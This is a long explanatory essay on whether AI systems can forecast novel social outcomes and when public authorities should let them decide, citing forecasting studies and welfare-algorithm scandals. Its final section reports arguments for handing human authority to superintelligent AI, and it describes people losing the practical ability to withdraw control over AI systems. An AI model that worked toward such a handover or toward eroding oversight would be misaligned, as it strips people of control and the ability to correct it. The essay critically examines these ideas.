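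Landgrebe and Smith mean "impossible" in a mathematical sense, and they compare human-level AI to a perpetual motion machine. They argue that more data and faster computers wouldn't help, because human conversations and moral choices depend so much on their setting that no collection of past examples can represent future ones, which leaves developers without adequate training data. In the second edition, they extend the argument to language models such as ChatGPT.

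### Does coping require an exact model?

Simon's main objection concerns the word "cope". People rely on rough, often flawed models of hurricanes and stock market crashes, and their best models of hurricanes run on computers. If rough models are enough for coping, a machine can use them too, and if not, people can't cope with such systems either.

Landgrebe and Smith could answer that people cope without any model, through abilities of a living brain that no program can copy. If so, a machine with a rough model might do much worse than a person in a new situation. That would need to be tested by experiment, with human performance as the standard, as their own definition requires. They also call themselves optimists about AI for narrower tasks. So even a sound proof that general AI is impossible would not rule out a machine that helps a benefits office.

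Simon also points out that a model can behave as hurricanes generally do without predicting when and where a particular one will reach land. Similarly, even if a system can't tell which jobseekers will find work after a training course, it might forecast the course's average effect, which is what matters for many policy decisions.

### Forecasting experiments before the results are out

Before running an experiment, economists often publish a description of what they will change and measure. In *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?*, the economist Eva Vivalt (2026) gave such descriptions to language models and asked them to forecast the results. One question was how much a pricing scheme would change the chance that a shop visitor buys something. She used only papers whose results came out after the model's knowledge cutoff, and the models could not search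 the web.

To compare effects on different outcomes, Vivalt expressed them in standard deviations, which measure how much an outcome varies from person to person. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, the most recent model she tested, answered 862 questions from 21 papers.

| Forecast | Median error | Average error | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.053 | 0.098 | 0.021 |
| Average effect in the other papers | 0.082 | 0.122 | 0.035 |
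| Earlier studies of the same programme (different sample) | 0.093 | 0.170 | 0.095 |

The last row comes from older research on development programmes, such as cash payments to poor families. Vivalt combined all but one of the studies of a programme to predict the result of the remaining one. The comparison is rough because the sample is different, but looking up earlier studies is probably what a careful office would do without AI.

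Suppose, for example, that 38% of jobseekers find work without a training course. One standard deviation is then √(0.38 × 0.62), or about 49 percentage points, so Astra's median error would be about 2.6 points. That should be accurate enough to tell a course that raises the employment rate by 24 points from a useless one, but not to reliably detect a gain of 2 points. Detecting a gain that small would still require a trial with thousands of people.

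Some of the error comes from the studies, because a published result is itself an estimate from a limited sample. Where she could, Vivalt allowed for this by averaging

(forecast − result)² − SE²,

where SE is the standard error of the result, which measures its sampling error. On the 538 questions where this was possible, Astra's adjusted error was 0.0145, compared with 0.0323 for predicting the average effect. That is a reduction of about 55%, compared with 43% on the same questions before the adjustment.

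The models also estimated the uncertainty of their forecasts fairly well. Vivalt asked each model for a range that should contain the result 80% of the time. For five of the six models, between 75% and 83% of results fell within the range. Forecasts with wider ranges tended to have larger errors, so an office could use the width to decide which programmes most need a trial.

### How far these results generalise

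Vivalt's sample favours questions that are easy to state precisely. Two AI models wrote 14,103 questions from the plans behind 39 papers, but only 1,459, from 36 papers, matched a published result closely enough and met her other conditions. She chose studies with detailed plans, which may be the easiest to forecast, and the models tended to do better on studies with longer plans. The effects of a minister's vague proposal might be much harder to forecast.

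A few papers also account for much of the error, so the average error is much larger than the median. A forecast could badly mislead an office whose programme resembled one in those papers.

A model may also have seen some of the results during training. Vivalt excluded studies with any earlier public findings. When she also dropped the papers that each model had forecast best, up to about half of the sample, the models still did better than the average effect.

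The study included no human forecasts of the same results, so it doesn't show whether AI is better than experts at this task. It is evidence against the broad claim that a system trained on records cannot forecast the effects of actions. The findings don't contradict the theorem about observational data, because the models' training text also includes reports of earlier experiments.

### Asking a model to play the participants

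Another method is to have a language model answer as the participants would. In a 2026 *Nature* study, Ashwini Ashokkumar and colleagues did this for 70 US survey experiments, which covered 469 effects and 119,330 participants. They had GPT-4 answer as a representative sample of Americans might, then compared the simulated groups to predict each effect. The predicted effects correlated strongly with the real ones, even for studies that were not public when GPT-4's training data ended. Pooled human forecasts were about as accurate.

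The correlations were lower for 606 effects from 15 megastudies, which test many treatments at once, but were comparable to those of pooled expert forecasts.

GPT-4 systematically overestimated the size of the effects, an error that a correlation does not show. Suppose three messages raise support for a policy by 1, 2 and 3 points, and a simulation predicts 3, 6 and 9. The correlation is perfect, although each prediction is three times the true effect. An office could use the simulation to pick the best message, but not to decide whether that message is worth its cost.

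Simulated answers can also look realistic but give the wrong effect. Suppose people score 40 for climate-friendly behaviour without a message and 45 with it. A simulation that gives 50 and 55 is 10 points too high both times but gets the 5-point effect right. One that gives 42 both times is closer to the real scores but shows no effect.

Li and Ji (2026), in *Statistical realism is not evidence that LLMs can estimate treatment effects*, found this problem in an experiment that tested 11 ways of changing people's climate beliefs and behaviour, with 59,508 participants in 62 countries. Three language models answered as each participant might. On a 0-to-100 scale, the models' answers were off by about 25 points on average, only slightly more than the roughly 23 points for simple formulas fitted to real answers. But the models' estimates of the effects were off by about 9 points, twice as much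 as the formulas' estimates.

Across countries, the realism of the answers was almost unrelated to the accuracy of the estimated effects. Li and Ji also tried choosing the prompt that gave the most realistic answers, as a researcher with no experiment to check against might do. This usually made the estimates less accurate. For Claude 3 Haiku, the error in the estimated effect on people's actions rose from 8.4 to 44.2 points.

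The models did worst on actions. Among the real participants, belief in climate change was only weakly correlated with what they did (0.11). In one model's simulated answers the correlation was 0.39, and with one prompt it rose to 0.75. Li and Ji think the models base people's simulated actions partly on their beliefs. All three models were small and are old by the standards of late 2026, so newer ones may do better. But realistic answers from a newer model would not show that it had predicted the effects correctly.

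### When simulated people interact

Errors can grow when simulated people respond to one another. *Bias Cascade* (Zheng, Yao and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with two people who each choose 0 or 1 at random and then choose again. The first person always repeats their choice. In the real pair, the second person sees that choice and copies it, so the two always agree in the second round, while in the simulated pair the second person sees it and does the opposite, so they never agree. Each person chooses 1 half the time in both pairs, so checking each person's behaviour separately would show no difference between them.

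Zheng and colleagues tested models on 30 experiments based on classic studies of human behaviour. The best score was 0.847 out of 1 when the models had to say whether a change would raise or lower an outcome, but 0.453 when they had to play the participants and produce the effect through their interactions.

The models had probably read about many of these studies, so the first score may partly reflect memory. The second score is low despite that possible advantage. For now, an office that wants to know how a group will react seems better off asking a model for a forecast than building a simulated town. Vivalt's results also came from asking models directly.

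### Forecasting contests with people

Vivalt and Ashokkumar studied experiments in settings that researchers controlled, whereas ForecastBench covers events in the wider world. It compares AI systems with superforecasters, people with outstanding records in earlier forecasting contests. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, several AI systems had become statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters in accuracy by July 2026.

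Half of the questions come from regularly updated data, such as share prices. The other half, called market questions, come from websites where people bet on or forecast events. The institute considers market questions the better test because they often require judgement about novel, one-off events. In July, a system from the company Cassi AI ranked above the superforecasters on these questions, the first time an AI had done so. The institute added that the overall results are more consistent with AI matching the superforecasters than with AI surpassing them.

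Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, disputes the comparison in *Not So Fast*. It objects that the human forecasts all date from July 2024, when the superforecasters worked largely alone and updated little. They normally discuss and revise their forecasts, and earlier research found that teams did better than individuals. The company also doubts that the questions are very novel. One was whether Lionel Messi would score more goals at the World Cup than Cristiano Ronaldo.

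The most serious objection to treating ForecastBench results as evidence that AI systems can handle new situations is that the systems may be copying people. ForecastBench shows contestants the market price for each question, which reflects what people on prediction-market websites think. GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices it saw.

In *The Copier Line*, Dominus (2026) calculated the score a contestant would get by repeating the price. On the scale below, 100 is perfect.

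| Forecaster | Score on market questions |
|---|---|
| Always answers 50% | 50 |
| ForecastBench's own AI models, without the price | 51.5 |
| The same models, with the price | 68.1 |
| Repeats the price | 70.9 |
| Superforecasters | 75.6 |
| Cassi AI's system | 76.6 |

Of 527 entries, 442 did significantly worse than the market price they saw. With so many entries, a few will beat the price by luck, and once Dominus allowed for this, none was demonstrably better. Cassi's system and the superforecasters did beat it when Dominus tested each alone. Dominus considers these separate tests fair because other people had already singled the two out. The superforecasters also saw the price, and one of them wrote that it looked about right. So the best AI system seems to improve on the market's judgement about as much as the superforecasters did in 2024, while most systems make it worse.

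This matters for unprecedented situations because a benefits office can't look up a market price for the effect of a new form. The models that scored 51.5 without a market price lacked the tools that the leading systems use to find and weigh evidence, so the leading systems would presumably do better, though the scores in the table don't show by how much.

Metaculus, a forecasting website, avoids the problem of old human forecasts by running a new comparison each season. In *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, Ben Wilson (2026) compares a team of ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best AI systems. A score of zero means the teams did equally well. The AI team scored −20.0 in the second quarter of 2025, −1.25 in spring 2026 and −0.26 in summer 2026. The summer gap is far too small to show that the professionals were better. In February, Metaculus (2026) had projected that AI could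 overtake the professionals by mid-2027.

The best individuals were still people. When Wilson ranked everyone individually, professionals took the top four places. They held six of the top ten, down from nine the season before.

Humans came first and second in the spring 2026 Metaculus Cup, a forecasting contest open to people and machines, and an AI system came third, according to Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*. AFP reported in October that AI systems had taken the top two places in the summer contest. In 2025, the forecaster Robert de Neufville thought AI could not compete with the best people on social and political questions, but in August 2026 he wrote in *Tetlock Among the Machines* that it was now close. Although he works with an AI forecasting company, the scores support his view.

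### How much the contests reveal about surprises

A forecaster with a good average score might still forecast rare events poorly. Dominus found that half of ForecastBench's market questions had a price within 5 points of 0% or 100%, so people already considered the answer nearly certain. The superforecasters were scored on only 57 market questions. Even if half of those were nearly certain, accurate prices would imply at most one or two upsets, which is too few to show whether people or machines are better at anticipating surprises.

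Forecasters did best relative to the market when the price was near 50%, which means people were unsure. But a real surprise is an event that most people were confident would not happen.

Good Judgment gives an example of the opposite problem, overreacting to a shock. When Silicon Valley Bank collapsed in 2023, markets swung towards the view that the US Federal Reserve would stop raising interest rates. Superforecasters hardly changed their forecasts, and they were right. The company argues that an AI system that relies on market prices would have moved with the market.

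Nobody tested an AI system on this in 2023, so that is a guess. Good Judgment describes a Financial Times test that provides some evidence for it. An AI system forecast the Federal Reserve's decisions from November 2024 onwards and did about as well as the market, whose prices it relied on heavily. Before the Fed cut rates in September 2025, superforecasters put the chance of a cut at 100%, while the AI system's forecast dipped below 90%. One such case proves little, since 90% is also a good forecast for something that happens. But a system that mostly follows the market will usually be wrong when the market is wrong.

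### Games with unknown rules

In forecasting contests, AI systems can draw on a great deal of written knowledge. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of simple games designed to make such knowledge useless. The games come without instructions, so players have to find out what each action does and what counts as winning. Their creator, François Chollet (2026), reported in March that people could solve all of the games and that the leading AI systems scored below 1%. Landgrebe and Smith had cited Chollet in 2022 as holding a view of general AI close to their own.

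By September GPT-6 Astra had largely solved the test. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports a score of 62.7% when the model could keep only the notes it chose to write, and 99.9% when it could also build on its earlier reasoning. In a run with the second set-up at the highest effort setting, it used fewer actions than the typical person on 96% of levels, so it was not just trying everything until something worked.

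The typical person here is the median of those who finished a level, out of about 500 members of the public. ARC Prize first used the second-best person, but its *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* explains that this made luck too important. The median is also easier to beat. The people had no scratch paper, while Astra kept detailed notes.

In those notes, Astra recorded where objects were, what rules they followed and which moves it planned, using a shorthand it made up for each game. In a separate test, it could also write and run code. For a maze with guards, it wrote one program to find a route, another to predict the patrols and a third to check those predictions against what happened. This is good evidence that a current system can build a usable model of something unfamiliar, which is the kind of understanding that decisions most clearly need.

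But the games are much simpler than a society. ARC Prize notes that the same action always has the same effect and that each game has a definite goal. The games also contain no people who might change their behaviour in response to the player. A failed move harms nobody, but an office that tries out a rule could harm its claimants. Astra succeeded in only 43% of cases in the simulated greenhouses and hospital wards of *ACED*.

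### When the rules of society change

Most of the social forecasts in these studies concern new cases within existing institutions. A particular election or interest rate decision has never happened before, but elections and central banks are familiar, and so are most of the treatments economists test. The results are good evidence that current AI can handle new combinations of familiar conditions, often about as well as skilled people. Results on ARC-AGI-3 show that it can learn unfamiliar rules, but not that it can predict how people will react to them.

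A few of the studies that Vivalt collected involve a change in the rules. One examines school phone bans, and another examines limits on buying sugary drinks with food stamps, which help poor Americans pay for groceries. Both came from a registry that supplied only 18 of Astra's 862 questions, so Vivalt's overall figures are almost no evidence of how well Astra forecasts such changes. These changes are also only mildly new, since schools had banned phones before and researchers had written about the effects.

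Simulating people doesn't get around this shortage of evidence. In *Mechanism Plausibility in Generative Agent-Based Modeling*, Zhao, Pham and Vincent (2026) argue that a simulation can reproduce a known pattern for the wrong reasons. They think that matching past outcomes isn't enough for an authority that wants to know what a new rule would do, and that the authority also needs some reason to believe the simulation produces behaviour in roughly the way people do.

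Suppose a benefits office plans to stop asking for proof of rent. A language model, unlike a fraud formula fitted to old claims, can draw on accounts of what happened when other offices dropped similar checks and suggest how landlords and claimants might take advantage of the new rule. Its forecast could still be wrong, because claimants may find a way to cheat that nobody has described.

Officials may not foresee it either. The contests compare AI with people on elections and interest rates, but none of the studies here compares them on a series of new rules. Governments change benefit rules often enough to allow this comparison. An authority could ask a language model and its own staff to forecast the results of each change before it takes effect. It could keep both sets private so that they don't influence the outcome, and score them a year later.

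## What has happened when governments let predictive systems decide?

Governments have used computers to score and sort people for years, mostly with systems far simpler than a current language model. Some of these systems did great harm. They failed for different reasons, and one of the worst was not trained on records, though critics often cite them as proof that machines trained on records should not govern social life.

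### Australia's Robodebt

Between 2015 and 2019 the Australian government used an automated scheme called Robodebt to reclaim supposed overpayments from people on benefits. According to The Daily Aus' *'Crude and cruel'*, the system compared the income people had reported each fortnight with the annual income on their tax returns. If the comparison suggested an overpayment, the system issued a debt notice without human oversight.

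To compare the two, the system spread a person's annual income evenly over the year. Suppose a student claimed benefits for 13 fortnights while earning nothing, then earned A$2,000 a fortnight for the other 13. Her A$26,000 averages to A$1,000 a fortnight over the year, so she seems to have hidden that amount each fortnight while on benefits. In The Conversation's *Why robodebt’s use of income averaging lacked basic common sense*, an expert witness explains that the method assumed steady earnings, which is unrealistic for students and many people who don't work standard hours.

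The Robodebt scheme raised A$1.73 billion in unlawful debts against more than 400,000 people, according to Mortgage Business' *Royal commission finds robodebt scheme cruel and crude*. The New Daily (2023) reports that the Federal Court ruled the scheme unlawful in 2019 and that the government settled with victims for A$1.2 billion in 2020. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme found that income averaging, as the scheme used it, did not produce accurate results.

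Robodebt is poor evidence for the argument from records, because it applied a fixed rule. Uneven earnings were not new either, and an official applying the formula by hand would have calculated the same false debts. Step 1, the lack of understanding, seems to fit better, since anyone who knew about casual work could have spotted the mistake.

Tribunals did spot the problem and rejected income averaging in numerous appeals, according to Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform*, but the scheme continued until 2019. The commission also heard that bureaucrats had ignored advice about whether the scheme was legal. Claimants who appealed could get their own debts cancelled, but the rule kept producing debts for everyone else.

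### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

The Dutch tax authority used a predictive risk model to score applications for childcare benefit. NL Times reports that the authority used the model to decide which parents a civil servant would check. DutchNews' *Childcare benefit report slams failings which ruined lives* (2024) reports that the authority wrongly accused tens of thousands of parents of fraud and ordered them to repay thousands of euros. Most of the families had low incomes, and the scandal brought down the government, according to Amnesty International's *Dutch childcare benefit scandal an urgent wake-up call to ban racist algorithms* (2021).

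The Netherlands Institute for Human Rights analysed all the applications from 2014 and 2018. It found that the authority was up to twice as likely to select parents of foreign descent for checks or enforcement. Officials had also treated dual nationality as a risk factor.

Two parliamentary inquiries examined much more than the model. The first concluded in 2020 that ministers, civil servants, parliament and even judges had all played a part, according to DutchNews' *‘Unparalleled wrong’ was done to parents accused of childcare fraud* (2020). The second found in 2024 that stricter fraud laws had led agencies to punish innocent mistakes, while cuts and digitization had left people with less help filling out forms, according to NL Times' *Fraud witch hunt report finds Dutch gov’t was “blind to the people”* (2024).

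If the authority had chosen parents for checks at random, parents of foreign descent would not have been overrepresented at that stage, but officials would still have made ruinous demands over small mistakes. So the model helps to explain who suffered, but the severity of the harm was partly due to the laws and the officials. The case supports Birhane's argument that predictors can add to existing injustice. It gives little support to steps 4 and 5, because the inquiries did not blame the disaster on a misunderstood cause or a sudden change in conditions. It also shows that having a person check each case is not enough to protect people.

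### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Amsterdam tried to build a fairer system for a similar task. City staff check welfare applications for mistakes and pass worrying ones to an investigator. According to Lighthouse Reports, the city designed a model called Smart Check to replicate this first screening. The Max Planck Society's *Automatically disadvantaged?* describes how the model calculated a risk score from information such as an applicant's address, family, income, assets and earlier claims.

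Amsterdam consulted outsiders and adjusted the training data to reduce bias. Even so, The Digital Speaker's technology commentary *Amsterdam’s AI Welfare Dream Just Became a Nightmare* says the model unfairly targeted migrants and men at first, and later Dutch nationals and women. The Dutch Algorithm Register's *Researchworthiness* entry for Smart Check lists it as out of use, with an end date of September 2023.

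The reversal has at least two possible explanations. The adjustment may have overcorrected the original bias, or the new applicants may have differed from those in the training data. Only the second explanation would support step 5. A full assessment would also require knowing how often staff unfairly flag applicants when they screen by hand. The city discovered the problem in a pilot, so the failure did far less damage than the Dutch and Australian scandals.

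### Good predictions in Wisconsin

From 2012 to 2023, Wisconsin's education department predicted which middle school pupils would not finish high school on time. Its Dropout Early Warning System used over 40 facts about each pupil, including test scores, absences and family income. *Difficult Lessons on Social Prediction from Wisconsin Public Schools* (Perdomo, Britton and colleagues, 2023) evaluated the system with data on more than 200,000 pupils.

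The system was good at sorting pupils by risk. Nearly 97% of those rated low-risk graduated on time, compared with 70% of those rated high-risk. By contrast, predictions of individual lives in the Fragile Families Challenge were weak.

Perdomo and colleagues tested whether the label helped pupils by comparing those whose scores fell just on either side of the cut-off for "high risk". The two groups differed in little but the label. The researchers estimated that the label raised the chance of graduating on time by 5%, with a 95% confidence interval from −2% to 12%, so the system may have had no effect or may have helped a good deal.

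One possible reason for the uncertain benefit is that schools did not know what to do with the scores. The department recommended that they look at high-risk pupils first but, according to *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025), gave them no set instructions for acting on a score. Nobody systematically recorded what help pupils received, so it is impossible to tell whether the help didn't work or many pupils never got any.

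Perdomo and colleagues also argue that the state didn't need individual scores. Wisconsin's districts are so segregated that, within a given school, facts about individual pupils barely help predict who will graduate. The state could have done about as much good by choosing pupils by school and district alone, if help works equally well for any pupil who is not already very likely to graduate. Five schools produced 10% of the state's dropouts, so the state might have made better use of the same records by giving those schools extra money.

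Randomised trials of other early warning systems have found modest benefits at best. In one trial of 73 schools and about 38,000 pupils, the schools that adopted a system had slightly less chronic absence after a year. Perdomo and colleagues say the system had no effect on the other outcomes, but *Unpacking the "Black Box" of AI in Education* (2023) cites the same trial as evidence that such systems also reduce course failure.

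Wisconsin is the best of these four cases for step 4. The predictions stayed accurate for years, but it is possible to know who is likely to drop out without knowing what would make them stay.

### From prediction to intervention

In *Against Predictive Optimization*, Wang, Kapoor and colleagues (2023) make this gap their central objection to predictive optimisation, which they define as using machine learning to predict a person's future and then making a decision about that person based on the prediction. The definition excludes fixed welfare rules such as Robodebt's. It also excludes forecasts of where crime will occur, because those are about places rather than people.

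One problem is that people at equal risk may respond differently to help. One pupil may be likely to leave school because she is struggling, and another because her family is moving to another city. The two may have the same score, but extra tutoring could help only the first.

Predictions also reflect what people already do about a risk. Wang and colleagues describe a hospital model that rated patients with asthma as less likely to need readmission. Their risk was lower because doctors tended to put them in intensive care. The prediction was right as long as doctors kept doing this, but a hospital that used it to move asthma patients to ordinary wards would have endangered them. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* therefore argues that hospitals should judge such models mainly by how they change treatment and what happens to patients.

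A focus on prediction can also make officials overlook better options. Courts use risk scores to decide whom to jail before trial, partly because some defendants miss their court dates. Wang and colleagues cite a study in which reminding people of those dates reduced missed appearances.

They raise six further objections:

- The model often predicts something other than what officials care about. Courts want to know who will commit a crime, but the records contain arrests, which also depend on where police patrol.
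- The training data may not match the place of use. One pre-trial tool was trained on 1.5 million cases from 300 American jurisdictions. Some places that use it have less than a tenth of the violent reoffending in those data, so its risk thresholds lead them to detain too many people.
- Individual lives are hard to predict. COMPAS, a commercial tool for predicting reoffending, had access to 137 facts about each defendant, but a formula with two facts was almost equally accurate.
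- Errors fall unequally on different groups. If reoffending is more common in one group than another, a score that means the same probability in both will generally produce different rates of false alarms.
- People need a way to challenge decisions, and explaining a complex model and hearing appeals uses up much of the money that automation was supposed to save.
- People change their behaviour in response to the score. An American proposal would have given kidneys to the patients who were likely to gain the most years of life. Because this favoured younger patients, it could have given people with kidney disease less reason to protect their kidneys.

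Wang and colleagues checked whether all seven objections applied to eight systems, including tools for hiring, lending and child protection. They found at least partial evidence for every objection in every system and concluded that predictive optimisation is illegitimate unless its developers can show otherwise.

Some of that evidence is indirect, because it comes from similar systems or from the researchers' own analysis. More importantly, several of the objections also apply to people. A judge who jails a defendant is also predicting, often knowing less about how earlier predictions turned out. Wang and colleagues accept that human judgement is noisy and biased, but they point out that officials could instead use simple public rules or a lottery among everyone who qualifies. When Covid-19 vaccines were scarce, American authorities gave priority to groups such as older people and health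 workers. People could understand and debate this rule, which would have been hard with an individual risk score.

### When a prediction is enough

The strongest case for public predictors starts from the same distinction but draws the opposite conclusion. *Prediction Policy Problems* (Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues, 2015) compares two decisions about rain. Someone deciding whether to pay for a rain dance needs to know whether dancing causes rain, but someone deciding whether to carry an umbrella only needs to know whether it will rain, because the umbrella won't affect the weather.

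In symbols, let a be the action, Y the outcome and π the payoff. A small change in the action changes the payoff by

dπ/da = ∂π/∂a + (∂π/∂Y) × (∂Y/∂a).

The first term is the direct value of the action. For an umbrella, this depends on whether it rains, so estimating it requires a prediction. The second term is the value of the action's effect on the outcome, and estimating it requires causal knowledge. This term is zero for an umbrella, because carrying one doesn't affect whether it rains. A rain dance is only useful if it brings rain, so its first term is zero.

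Screening benefit requests for fraud is close to an umbrella problem, because reviewing a request doesn't change whether it was fraudulent. This helps explain how DWP's model can be useful without modelling causes. Helping pupils graduate is different, because the aim is to change the outcome.

Kleinberg and colleagues' main example is hip and knee replacement. The operation is painful and takes months to recover from, so it does little good for a patient who soon dies of something else. The researchers used records from Medicare, the American public insurer for older people, to predict which patients would die between one and twelve months after surgery. About 4% of all patients died in that period, compared with about 44% of patients in the top 1% of predicted risk.

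Kleinberg and colleagues estimated that giving the operations of the riskiest 10% of patients to other eligible patients would avoid 10,512 futile operations a year. But it would also delay surgery for 38,533 people who would have survived the year, nearly four for each futile operation avoided. Wang and colleagues object that the model ignores how much each patient would gain and what risks they are willing to take. Kleinberg and colleagues had looked for differences in need and found that high-risk patients had made about as many visits to doctors for joint pain as others. This is some evidence that their need was similar, but it doesn't show what each patient would choose. Wang and colleagues consider their objection weaker if the hospital reconsiders only the riskiest 1%.

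### Judges and algorithms

Kleinberg and colleagues also studied bail in New York City. American judges decide whether to release defendants before trial largely by predicting what the defendants will do if released. Comparing judges with an algorithm is difficult because nobody knows what jailed defendants would have done. But courts assign cases to judges more or less at random, and some judges release more people than others. The behavior of defendants released by lenient judges therefore gives some idea of what similar defendants jailed by stricter judges would have done.

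By one estimate, a rule that jailed the riskiest defendants could have reduced crime by 14.4% to 24.7% without jailing more people, or jailed 18.5% to 41.9% fewer people without increasing crime. The lower figures rest on the very pessimistic assumption that every defendant the judges jailed would otherwise have committed a crime.

The economist Ashesh Rambachan examined 758,027 pre-trial decisions in the same city. Courthouse News' *Can algorithms help judges make decisions* reports that at least 32% of the judges made decisions inconsistent with expected utility maximisation. Roughly, this means that accurate predictions and a consistent way of weighing the downsides of jail against the risks of release could not together explain whom they released.

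These studies are good evidence that judges make avoidable mistakes, which counts against the argument from records' unstated assumption that human decision-makers would cope better. But they don't show what would happen if a court adopted an algorithm. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* warns that judges may ignore a score that conflicts with their own priorities. And not every algorithm does better than people. Wang and colleagues cite a study in which COMPAS was no more accurate than members of the public with little or no knowledge of criminal justice.

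### A randomised trial in child protection

The best evidence of benefit comes from a trial that Grimon and Mills ran in a Colorado county between November 2020 and March 2022 and describe in *Better Together?* (2025). When someone reports that a child may be in danger, a team of about five social workers has a few minutes to decide whether to send an investigator. They often get it wrong. Grimon and Mills calculate that in California most children with a first confirmed case of abuse or neglect had an earlier report that nobody investigated.

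The county's algorithm gave each child a score from 1 to 20 for the risk that the authorities would remove the child from home within two years. It relied mainly on the family's past contact with the agency and did not use the new allegation. The trial covered 4,681 children. The team could see the score for about half of the families, chosen at random, but it always made the decision itself.

| Outcome | Without score | With score |
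|---|---|---|
| Hospital admissions for injury, per 100 children | 16.6 | 13.2 |
| Children among the worst 1% for harm | 1.5% | 0.6% |

Grimon and Mills used hospital records to measure harm because the agency's own records partly reflect its decisions. A combined index of six kinds of hospital visit fell by 0.05 standard deviations (p = 0.046). The fall in injuries was less certain (p = 0.068). They had chosen the six measures in advance, but not the method of combining them or the analysis of the worst 1%. The trial is therefore encouraging evidence of a benefit, but another trial would need to confirm it. A trial of a similar tool elsewhere could not reliably show whether children were better off, because of how it randomised cases and because the pandemic disrupted it.

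The result is also relevant to step 5. The model was trained on cases from 2010 to 2014, yet its scores still predicted harm to children six to twelve years later, during a pandemic. It was trained to predict an official decision, removal from home, rather than harm itself, which is the kind of mismatch Wang and colleagues warn about. But higher scores were also associated with more harm in hospital records, which the developers had not used.

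Teams with the score made better choices about which families to investigate, though they did not investigate more families overall or more of the children with high scores. Grimon and Mills think the score summed up the family's history, leaving the team more time to consider the new allegation, which the algorithm had no data on. Teams with the score also wrote more in their notes about recent changes in the family, which fits this explanation.

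Without the score, teams in the trial were about 60 percentage points more likely to investigate low-risk Black children than other low-risk children. With it, they investigated both groups at similar rates. This finding is tentative because the trial included only 170 Black children.

Grimon and Mills conclude that social workers with the score probably did better than either the workers or the algorithm would have done alone. The trial directly compared workers with and without the score. The comparison with the algorithm alone is less certain because the law did not allow it to decide by itself, so they had to estimate how it would have done.

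## When should a public authority let an AI system decide?

In the Colorado trial, social workers who saw a risk score made better choices about which families to investigate. But a county can't work out from a score how much intrusion into family life is acceptable to protect a child. An authority that wants to use AI has to choose an aim and the means of achieving it, and the case for letting AI choose is much stronger for the means than for the aim.

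### Aims and means

Suppose gas prices double in November, and a European city sets aside €1 million for emergency rent support, enough to give 1,000 households €1,000 each. Two thousand households qualify. Half are far behind on their rent, and half have only just fallen behind. A grant would clear a small debt but pay off little of a large one.

| Household | Evicted without grant | Evicted with grant | Evictions prevented by 1,000 grants |
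|---|---|---|---|
| Deep in arrears | 40% | 38% | 20 |
| Newly behind | 15% | 5% | 100 |

If the council wants to prevent as many evictions as possible, it should pay the households that are newly behind. If it wants to help the people in the worst position, it might pay those deep in arrears. If it thinks everyone who qualifies deserves an equal chance, it could draw lots, which would prevent about 60 evictions. If every figure in the table were certain, an AI system could forecast the results of each policy, but the council would still have to choose between them. Pournaras, Majumdar and colleagues (2026), in *Democracy in the Era of Artificial Intelligence*, point out that there is no established science for deciding which goal a society should optimise for.

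The argument for letting the people governed choose the aims is that they disagree about them. Residents want different things from the fund but must all live with one policy, and knowing more about the consequences doesn't entitle anyone to overrule the rest. So they need a procedure that they can take in part in and whose results they can later reverse. This argument doesn't depend on AI lacking understanding or forecasting badly, and it would apply equally to a panel of brilliant economists.

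Even if a good enough system could predict how residents would vote, its prediction would not count as their vote, just as an accurate forecast that a woman would agree to sell her house is not a sale. Residents may also change their minds once they start arguing with one another.

In practice, aims and means overlap. If the system checks whether applicants are eligible, someone has to decide how bad it is to refuse an eligible household compared with paying an ineligible one. If the council considers a wrongful refusal five times as bad, the system should refuse only when the chance of ineligibility is above 5/6, or about 83%. A programmer who treats the two errors as equally bad sets the cut-off at 50% and so makes a political decision, perhaps without noticing. The council should therefore vote on settings like this one too.

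### The case for delegating more

In November 2026, AI companies began arguing publicly about how much authority to delegate to AI. Madison Mills (2026) reported in the Axios article *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* that some Anthropic employees think humanity will, and in many cases should, hand authority to superintelligent systems. By her account, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and others reason that if AI is demonstrably better than people at jobs such as averting disasters, it would be irrational, and perhaps wrong, for people to keep control of those jobs. Supporters draw an analogy with self-driving cars, arguing that if the cars are safer than human drivers, people should drive much less.

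The comparison works for cars because nearly everyone agrees that a car should arrive without hitting anyone. It supports letting a machine choose the means once people agree on what counts as success, but people disagree about what would count as success for the rent fund.

A better argument is that democracies already give wide powers to people nobody elected. When a central bank raises interest rates, it helps savers and hurts borrowers without asking either group. A parliament could give an AI system a similar mandate, and this could be legitimate if parliament wrote the mandate and could withdraw it. But parliament might lose the practical ability to withdraw it, even if the law stayed the same. If the officials who used to do the work have left and nobody understands how the system reaches its decisions, parliament can't easily return those decisions to people. *Anthropic CEO warns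 against handing human control over to AI* (Castro, 2026) reports a similar fear from the historian Yuval Noah Harari, who worries that within 5 to 20 years people will no longer understand finance, politics or science.

Competition might also push people to give up control, whether or not they should. In *The Silent Consensus*, an essay giving his own views, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, Dean Ball, imagines a firm whose AI systems do better without human managers slowing them down. Its owners have a strong reason to stop interfering, and if the same thing happened across the economy, people would lose control of it. Ball doesn't welcome this. In *Being Against Handoverism*, the blogger thezvi argues that critics of a handover have no stable alternative except not building superintelligent AI, the only one he knows of that isn't at least as bad. A city council faces less competition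 than a firm, so it is freer to keep slower human decisions, although a tight budget can create similar pressure.

### What the company leaders disagree about

Amodei rejected the Axios report the same day. In a post quoted in NDTV Profit's *Dario Amodei Calls 'Human Free Will' Claims About AI 'Absurd'*, he wrote that advocates of autocracy have always promised better and faster decisions. He argued that even if they were right, a society should not give up legitimacy or self-determination for efficiency, and that this "applies word for word against governance by AI". This is the argument from authorisation again, which doesn't depend on AI making bad decisions.

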